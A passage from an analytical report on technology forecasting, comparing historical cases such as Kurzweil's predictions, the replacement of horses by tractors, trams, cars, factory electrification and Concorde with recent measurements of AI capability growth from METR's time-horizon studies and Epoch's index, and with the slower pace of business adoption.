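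Even a forecast with numbers can be hard to judge. Muehlhauser's list of checkable forecasts includes a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. This was right for new cars, which averaged about 28.5 in official tests, but too high for all the cars on the road, which averaged about 22.

Another of his examples is a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000, or about 17 per cent a year. The forecast almost certainly refers to nuclear power, because the Community's total capacity was already far larger. The six countries that were members in 1967 had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, so the forecast was about four times too high.

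Muehlhauser was looking for a study of varied forecasts and deliberately excluded studies that covered only quantities with long data series, so his doubts do not apply to the cost hindcasts.

### Why gradings of Kurzweil disagree

Ray Kurzweil bases his predictions on exponential growth. Gradings of his record range from 86 per cent correct to 7 per cent, so it may be weaker evidence against extrapolation than it seems.

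The higher figure comes from Kurzweil. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions and counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", which mostly meant they were a year or two late. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, later repeated the figure. In 2013 the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they judged roughly half true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged most of the predictions false. The 7 per cent comes from a software engineer who checked the predictions in a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited.

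These graders used different lists and different standards. Kurzweil judged his own work and accepted some predictions that came true late. Predictions for 2019 also did worse than those for 2009, so a list with more long-range predictions would get a lower score even from the same judge. The volunteers had less reason to be generous, which makes their result for 2009 more believable than his. None of the three figures measures how accurate forecasts from exponential trends are, because all the lists mix predictions about computing power with predictions about products and daily life.

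The engineer's wider results are harder to dismiss because he did not choose people for having failed. He began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone on it had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku, who also relied on exponential progress continuing, scored 3 per cent. The programmer Steve Yegge, who had detailed knowledge from working at Amazon and Google, scored 50 per cent.

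But the engineer chose Yegge and the other successful predictors from memory because they had good records, so his comparison is better evidence that famous futurists predict badly than that detailed knowledge makes people accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, which is easier than predicting what the world will be like in twenty years.

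Holden Karnofsky judged futurists more favourably in his 2022 review "The track record of futurists seems … fine", which is listed in EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*. He relied on gradings of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They mostly imagined future inventions and ways of life rather than extending measured trends, so we can learn little about extrapolation from their record.

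### Trends, products and habits

The good results for cost trends and the bad results for futurists mostly come from different tasks. The hindcasts extended one measured quantity at its past rate, while the futurists also had to predict which products would exist and how people would use them. In 1999, for example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second and that people would produce most text by speaking to a computer. Graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars reached that speed in 2008. Speech recognition was on sale by then too, but most people still typed.

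Some of Kurzweil's errors, though, were bad extrapolations. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not speeding up.

The hindcasts tested steady rates, so they don't support that second step. Nagy and colleagues do cite evidence that information technology has improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, but that is no reason to expect human lifespans to do the same.

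Detailed knowledge can also help a forecaster choose which quantity to extrapolate. Kurzweil expected computer performance to improve faster and faster, but chip engineers at the time already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. The number of transistors on a processor stayed within the range of its old trend until at least 2018, but clock speeds, which had risen quickly in the 1990s, have increased only slowly since about 2005. A forecaster who knew only the transistor trend could have predicted the number of transistors correctly and still been wrong about how fast a computer would run an ordinary program.

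## When does rising capability change society?

A forecaster can predict a capability correctly and still be wrong by decades about when it will affect society, because that depends on adoption. Adoption may not happen until the technology is good or cheap enough for a given job, or until somebody has built the roads, trained the workers or changed the laws it depends on. It may also never happen, because too few people want the result at the price.

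### How fast engines replaced horses

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in a short essay, "Horses" (2025), that steady progress can have sudden effects. In his account, engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two hundred years and had little effect on horses for most of that time. Then 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He thinks AI may overtake people at their jobs just as abruptly.

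The US Department of Agriculture's count of horses and mules on American farms, in *Livestock and Livestock Products*, supports his claim about the long wait but not the one about the sudden end.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | |
| 1880 | 12.2 million | +7.8 million |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +13.0 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −6.3 million (−25%) |
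| 1940 | 13.9 million | −5.0 million (−26%) |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −6.3 million (−45%) |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | −4.7 million (−61%) |

Between 1840 and 1920 the number of horses grew almost sixfold, about as fast as the human population, even though railways were spreading across the country. Trains took over long journeys, but people still needed horses to get themselves and their goods to the station. Some people had predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make the horse obsolete. Matthew Lowenstein, in a Hoover Institution discussion, said they were right in the long run but wrong about how easy the horse would be to replace.

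The number fell by 60 per cent from 1930 to 1950, not 90. By 1959 it was 88 per cent below its 1920 level, so a 90 per cent fall took about forty years. The decline was surprisingly even, at 5 to 6.3 million animals in each of the three decades after 1920. The annual percentage decline rose from under 3 per cent in the early 1920s to about 12 per cent in the early 1950s, partly because similar losses came out of a smaller total. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief used the same analogy in 1966 but compared 1910 with 1960, a fifty-year span that fits the record better than Jones's twenty.

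Jones could reply that a count of animals doesn't show how quickly farmers changed their minds. A horse can work for fifteen years or more, so a farmer who stopped breeding in 1925 might still have had a team in 1940. A better test is how much of the work horses did, and that evidence supports him more. Figures in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) imply that in 1941 horse-drawn machines planted almost 80 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters and cut about three-quarters of the hay. By 1956 they planted about 12 per cent and cut 5 per cent. These shares are rough, because Csorba assumed that a farm with a tractor never used horses for such jobs. Still, within fifteen years tractors took over most of the work that horses had been doing, and much of this happened twenty years or more after horse numbers peaked.

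Horses lost other farm jobs earlier. In 1941 they pulled the drills on only about 40 per cent of the land that farmers sowed with grain drills. The number of horses off farms fell even sooner, from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920, according to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925). That was a fall of 46 per cent, while the number on farms hardly changed.

### Many thresholds instead of one

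The tractor had to pass a separate threshold for each kind of farm work. Gross (2018), in *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology*, found that early tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they could do, but spread further only after makers built more versatile ones. Early models could pull a plough but could not easily weed between rows of growing corn. International Harvester's Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both.

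Many farmers therefore kept both a tractor and horses. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2000) describes this as a long intermediate stage and explains it largely by the technical limits of early tractors. As late as 1940, most farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor but neither horses nor mules, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

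The threshold also depended on the size of the farm. Suppose a tractor costs $300 a year to own and saves $3 an acre. It pays for itself on a farm with more than 100 acres of suitable crops. If the yearly cost falls to $150, 50 acres is enough. A steady fall in cost therefore makes tractors worthwhile for a few more farms at a time, starting with the largest. Csorba reported that a tractor could halve the operating cost per acre of some jobs in the South, but that a farmer with a small plot of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford one without doing paid work for neighbours.

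The number of American tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to official figures quoted by Southeast AgNet (2026). Manuelli and Seshadri's model of farming, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, reproduces this slow rise without stubborn farmers or other obstacles to adoption. In the model, tractors were not worth much more than horses until tractors improved and farm wages rose. If that is right, someone forecasting tractor use in 1920 would have needed to predict wages as well as improvements in tractors.

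How sudden a replacement looks depends on how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose the most demanding use needs twice the performance of the least demanding. If performance improves by 20 per cent a decade, the rate Jones gives for engines, the catch-up formula for disk drives and batteries gives a gap of 38 years between replacement in the least demanding use and in the most demanding. At 50 per cent a year, the gap is less than two years. Horses happened to take about 38 years to disappear from farms, but nobody has measured how far apart the thresholds for farm work were, and tractors needed better steering, tyres and attachments as well as better engines.

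Jones's other example, chess, works the same way. He says chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A program that scores 10 per cent against a particular grandmaster has to gain about 760 points to score 90 per cent, which takes only fifteen years at that rate. But chess is a single task, and most jobs combine many tasks with different thresholds, so a job can change gradually even when some of its tasks change fast.

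### Why trams spread faster than cars

Electric trams replaced horses much faster than tractors did. About 16 per cent of American street railway track was electric in 1890, and about 97 per cent was in 1902. Pulling a car for a mile cost 8 to 11 cents with horses and about 1.5 cents with electricity. The saving was so large that nearly every tram company passed its threshold for switching at once, whatever the size of its city.

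Electric trams also needed few complements. The company that would save money by switching already had routes, passengers and the right to run along the street. It had to put up wires, find a supply of electricity and often lay stronger rails, but it could arrange most of this itself, and passengers could travel as before.

Motorists in 1900 controlled hardly any of what their cars needed. Kanger and Schot report that fewer than one in ten big-city roads had asphalt, and that drivers had no proper network of fuel and repair shops. Car clubs published maps, put up road signs and ran driving courses. A volunteer, William Eno, wrote New York's first traffic rules, which date from 1903, and accepted no payment until 1913. The Federal Aid Road Act of 1916 and the Federal Highway Act of 1921 provided national money for roads.

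Cars also required people to change their minds about what streets were for. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how Americans in the early twentieth century treated streets as places to walk, trade and play, and blamed drivers when children died there. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car in the city to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Over the following years the motor industry and its allies promoted the idea that pedestrians should keep out of the way, and popularised the insult "jaywalker" for those who did not. A forecaster could not have predicted this outcome from trends in engine power or car prices.

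It is less clear whether the complements have to come first. Kanger and Schot argue that the number of users rises sharply only after the surrounding system has stabilized, with a standard design, good roads and settled habits of use. *Socio-Technical Transition as a Co-Evolutionary Process*, a University of Maryland dissertation on the same period, found that carmakers improved cars and cut their cost while reaching the mass market, not before. More than half of American families owned a car by 1929, only thirteen years after the first federal road act, so car ownership and the road network probably grew together. Early buyers lobbied for better roads, which brought in more buyers. A missing complement may therefore not stay missing, though its absence makes the date of mass adoption harder to predict.

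### Electric motors in factories

Electric power reached American factories soon after Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but it did little to raise national productivity for about forty years. The economic historian Paul David made this case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were asking why computers had not yet made the economy more productive. Electric motors provided about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, and their share did not reach half until about 1920.

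David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, so managers arranged the floor around the shaft rather than the order of the work. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and it often had several storeys so that the shafts could be shorter. If one belt broke, a whole group of machines might stop.

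At first, most factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But doing this properly required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had little reason to scrap it. Electricity also had to become cheap, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it.

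Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s. David found that the spread of small electric motors could statistically account for about half of the jump. This finding is a correlation across industries, and other things changed in the same years, including a sharp fall in immigration that gave employers a reason to save labour.

Later economists have questioned how widely David's account applies. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014) compared factory electrification in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and did not find a general productivity boost in the 1920s. If electric motors reliably produced such gains after a delay, other countries that adopted them should have had similar gains. Martin Fiszbein and colleagues used detailed American records from 1890 to 1940 and found that productivity rose fairly soon in the places and industries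 that electrified. This fits part of David's account, since national figures can stay flat for years while a few factories do well. But it suggests that much of the delay came before owners adopted electricity, and that they did not need decades to learn to use it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If most of the delay comes before adoption, cheaper power or easier credit would shorten it. If people need decades to redesign their work, even a fast adopter will have to wait. David's forty years are only one case, so they are a poor guide to how long the next technology will take.

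### Supersonic airliners

Concorde met its technical goals, but hardly any airlines bought it. In 1962 the British and French governments agreed to build it, and in January 1976 it began carrying passengers at about twice the speed of sound. It could fly from London to New York in around three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. A forecaster who extrapolated airliner speeds from the propeller planes of the 1940s through the jets of the late 1950s could have predicted Concorde, but airliners today cruise at roughly the speed of those first jets.

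The cost of developing Concorde rose from an estimated £160 million in 1962 to more than £1.1 billion, and inflation explains only part of the increase. Airlines took options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, and most others followed. Britain and France built 20, including prototypes, and only 14 entered airline service, all with their national airlines. Taxpayers had therefore spent about £80 million on development for each aircraft in service.

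The airlines had sound reasons to refuse Concorde. It had about 100 seats and burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which carried about four times as many people. Its sonic boom was so loud that the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the most profitable routes. Concorde therefore also lacked a complement, legal permission. Even over the ocean, most travellers would not pay the extra fare. Suppose a supersonic ticket costs $2,000 more each way and saves three and a half hours. Only someone who values an hour at more than about $570 should buy it.

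A few thousand people did value their time that highly, or enjoyed the trip, and British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for years after the governments had written off the development cost. Both airlines retired it in 2003. Concorde was "not wanted" in the sense that too few people would pay a price that covered its costs. In June 2025 the US president ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on overland supersonic flights, and several companies are trying to build quieter and cheaper aircraft. They may find a larger market, although Concorde never became cheap in its 27 years of service.

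Early cars were expensive too, but Ford could cut their price because much of it came from slow manufacturing. Much of Concorde's cost came from the physics of flying at twice the speed of sound. A forecaster could have seen that difference in 1962 by asking what a ticket would have to cost rather than how fast the aircraft would fly.

### What to state besides the trend

A forecast of a technology's effects should give the trend, the threshold for each important use, the complements, who pays for them and who gains, and how long the effects will take to arrive after the technology passes the threshold. A good forecast for the tractor in 1920 might have gone as follows.

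The tractor would have to weed row crops as well as plough, at a lower cost per acre than a team of horses, on a farm of a stated size. It would need new implements, fuel and repairs within reach of the farm, and either bigger farms or neighbours who ploughed for a fee. The farmer would pay for almost all of this out of savings on wages and feed, so a fall in crop prices or wages would slow the change. Both fell in the early 1930s. Since a team of horses lasts many years and most farms were small, the change would probably take decades even after a suitable tractor went on sale.

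It also matters whether the people who pay are the ones who benefit. Tram companies adopted new technology quickly because they kept the savings. Motorists could buy their own cars but had to persuade taxpayers to build the roads. Concorde was built without enough customers because governments paid for it.

Forecasters should give the delay as a range, which they can base on whichever complement is slowest to change. A new phone app might take only a few months, but factory buildings last for decades, and laws can change very quickly or not at all.

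Putting a probability on each part shows how quickly a confident forecast weakens. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a technology reaches its threshold by 2035, a 50 per cent chance that the complements are ready by then if it does, and a 60 per cent chance that enough people will pay if both happen. The chance of a large effect by 2035 is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. Recording each part separately also makes it possible to check later which one was wrong. Forecasts for Concorde, for example, were right about its speed but wrong about the number of customers.

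## What happened to the AI systems that were called toys?

Between 2018 and 2022, some researchers and journalists described language models, the programs behind chatbots, as toys. The model behind the first ChatGPT could finish programming jobs that take a person about half a minute. By the spring of 2026, the best models could finish some jobs that take a person two working days, but the share of businesses using AI was growing much more slowly.

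### The verdicts of 2018 to 2022

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked back at talks he had given between about 2018 and 2021. At the time, he thought that language models were "fun toys to play around with" but had "no practical real world utility". He expected them to help with a few specific tasks, such as translation, and he still thought so after OpenAI released GPT-3. When Google's much larger PaLM could explain jokes, he found this cute but not yet useful. His reason was that the models were trained to predict the next piece of a text, and he was fairly sure that this would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs.

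Carlini wrote this a week before he joined the AI company Anthropic, so he had a new reason to think well of language models. But people rarely admit to mistakes they didn't make, so his account is probably accurate.

On 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Atlantic published an article by Ian Bogost with the subtitle "Treat it like a toy, not a tool". Bogost designs games, and he meant "toy" more kindly than it sounds. He compared language models to a musical instrument for playing with text, and thought they could be a revelation to people who stopped expecting them to supply knowledge. Twelve days later, *Reality and Hype in the 2020s* (Splice Today, 2022) described how ChatGPT had enthralled its writer at first, "but as a toy", and had bored him within days.

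Opinion was mixed even in that first week. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists Bogost's article beside one in Mashable that called ChatGPT "amazing, creative, and totally wrong" and one in the New York Times about its "brilliance and weirdness".

The critics described the product fairly. The Splice Today writer repeatedly asked it how many fingers Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler, had. Most of the answers were wrong, and one combined the fact that he had lost fingers in combat with the assumption that he still had all of them. *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer's Impression of a Know-It-All* quotes Bogost's observation that prose that seemed startling in a chat looked terrible in a professional magazine essay. The Language Log post includes the judgment that a language model reliable enough to run millions of homes was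 still "a long, long way away".

Test scores at the time would have led a forecaster to overestimate these systems. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had beaten people on a standard test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

### METR's time horizon

Ordinary tests are a poor basis for a trend because models soon get nearly every question right, and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to solve this by measuring each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

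METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. It gives the AI model tools, such as the ability to run code, and has it attempt each task six times.
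4. It fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The curve is the same S-shape that forecasters use for ceilings, but here it slopes downwards because longer tasks are harder:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures make b about 0.8, and the curve then implies that GPT-5 would succeed on about 26 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours.

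A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model's chances on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the horizon is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

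| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | About 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
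| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The figure for GPT-3.5 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-tested older models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 in the re-test. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation in the runs, and to a lesser extent to its new testing software. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to 20 per cent, so the 2025 figures may be slightly too high.

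### How fast the horizon doubles

In the January figures, the horizon doubles about every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The next table starts from Opus 4.5 and shows when the horizon would reach a working week and a working year at each rate.

| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
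|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | June 2027 | June 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2026 | December 2027 |

The choice of window therefore moves the second date by two and a half years. A recent window shows a real change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so a few unusual ones can distort the trend, as a few unusual years did with car prices. The estimate also depends on the tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

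*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, gives one reason to distrust the fastest figure. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of roughly six minutes in METR's tests, so a trend that starts in 2024 includes some of this easy stretch. Later growth has had to come from tasks that do get harder for AI as they take people longer.

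Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic timing error could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

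### Readings above 16 hours

To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the interval around its estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

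*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress was still exponential on some tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

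Critics had already objected to METR's tasks. In January 2026, Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers. For example, the tasks don't require cooperating with colleagues, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few of them. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into the tasks but thought it strange to measure their difficulty by how long they take people, and stranger to extrapolate the result to other kinds of work.

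METR accepts much of this. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, with less detailed data. The horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and it found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it. So the graph is good evidence of rapid progress on checkable programming tasks but weak evidence about a manager's job, and Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from it.

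### Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It links the easy tests to the hard ones through models that took several of them. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year between the last two. According to Epoch's own trend lines, the pace increased in 2024 and has been about 14 or 15 points a year since then.

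A point on this index has no everyday meaning, but the technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is between the two faster rates in METR's January figures. This agreement is mildly reassuring because many of Epoch's tests are unrelated to METR. But both measures rely mainly on questions with checkable answers, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

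High scores also don't guarantee a better product. In early December 2026, the blogger TheZvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT 6.2 Astra, then the newest leading model, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He mostly kept using Opus 5.5.

### Forecasts and results

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test results more often than they have overestimated them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, predicted results on several AI tests. Across four of the questions, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Google DeepMind and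 OpenAI both reported scores at that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on its current panel still seemed to be underestimating progress substantially.

People who watched the trends closely also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reviewed her January prediction that the longest 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15. The record in January was about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 within weeks, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview had passed 15 by May. Cotra, who had since joined METR, did not take the exact figures literally, but she thought her forecast had been much too conservative. She had based it on the long-run doubling time, with only a small allowance for a faster one.

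Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up until machines far surpass people. One of its curves put the 80 per cent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against the curve. Another pointed out that GPT-5 had scored about 75 per cent on a programming test, while the scenario had the score at 85 per cent by the end of that month. They were right about 2025. But by Naam's reading, METR's chart reached four hours at 80 per cent with Mythos Preview in early 2026, so on this measure the curve was only a few months early. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between.

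AI companies have also overestimated what they would deliver. Anthropic said it would probably release a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus in late 2024, but it never did. According to Carlini, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an expensive model released in early 2025, scored only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests. He thought at the time that this might be the start of a plateau. He mentioned the American space programme, whose share of federal spending grew about fortyfold between 1958 and the mid-1960s. Someone extrapolating from that trend in 1965 could have predicted bases on the moon, but the share halved within about five years and never recovered.

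Progress in language models has similarly depended on spending. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later, so the cost roughly quadrupled every year. No company can keep that up indefinitely. But he knew of no physical law that would stop language models from improving, the way physics stops a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. Critics had proposed several limits, and Carlini himself had proposed one about coherent paragraphs, but models had passed many of them. He still expected some obstacle to end the exponential growth but admitted that he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. In 2025 he thought that AI could reach human level within three years or plateau for five. The figures for 2026 don't look like a plateau, though they cover less than two of those five years.

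### Success at real work

Two AI companies have published figures for their own staff's tasks, and the results are far below METR's. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents (models that use tools and carry out several steps on their own) succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's chart that spring had shown models succeeding half the time on tasks of 16 hours or more. The agents' success rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model to 35 per cent for starting one and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

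Naam uses these figures to argue that the famous graphs overstate the models' ability to do real work. He calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects unclear instructions and other complications that METR's tasks leave out.

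He also says that the gap is growing, and this depends on which success rate one follows. OpenAI's figures for March and October are:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could handle at that level of reliability had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is not obviously slower than METR's long-run trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80 per cent reliability. Both can be true if the agents succeed more often at longer tasks but still make mistakes on short ones. A company that has to check every result will care more about Naam's figure. The mix of tasks may also have changed during the year, since researchers who trust an agent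 more will probably give it harder work.

### What businesses and programmers have done with it

The share of American firms that reported using AI on one Census Bureau question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. If METR's horizon doubled every four months, it quadrupled in eight. The two measures are hard to compare directly, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent and a firm counts as a user whether one employee or all of them use AI. But a forecaster who expected adoption to grow as fast as measured capability would have been badly wrong.

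Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured what programmers produced. MIT Sloan's account of their work, from September 2026, reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but raised software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is only part of making software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, test it and fix what goes wrong. If coding took 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 per cent:

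1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.3

The 36 per cent is only the figure chosen to make the calculation balance, and coding activity isn't the same as speed. Still, with that figure, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent if the other work stayed the same. The download figures are more discouraging, because they suggest that people did not want much more software than before, or could not find it.

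The OpenAI researchers who build these systems use them far more. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and that the heaviest users used nearly ten times as much. These researchers know the tools well, work mostly on computers and don't pay for what they use. They show how quickly use can rise when almost nothing limits it, which is true of few other workplaces.

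In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who consider AI a normal technology, as he does, prefer market indicators, while those who expect utopia or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. His critics cite METR's graph and Epoch's index in response.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the "normal technology" view in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly, because people and organisations can change only so fast.

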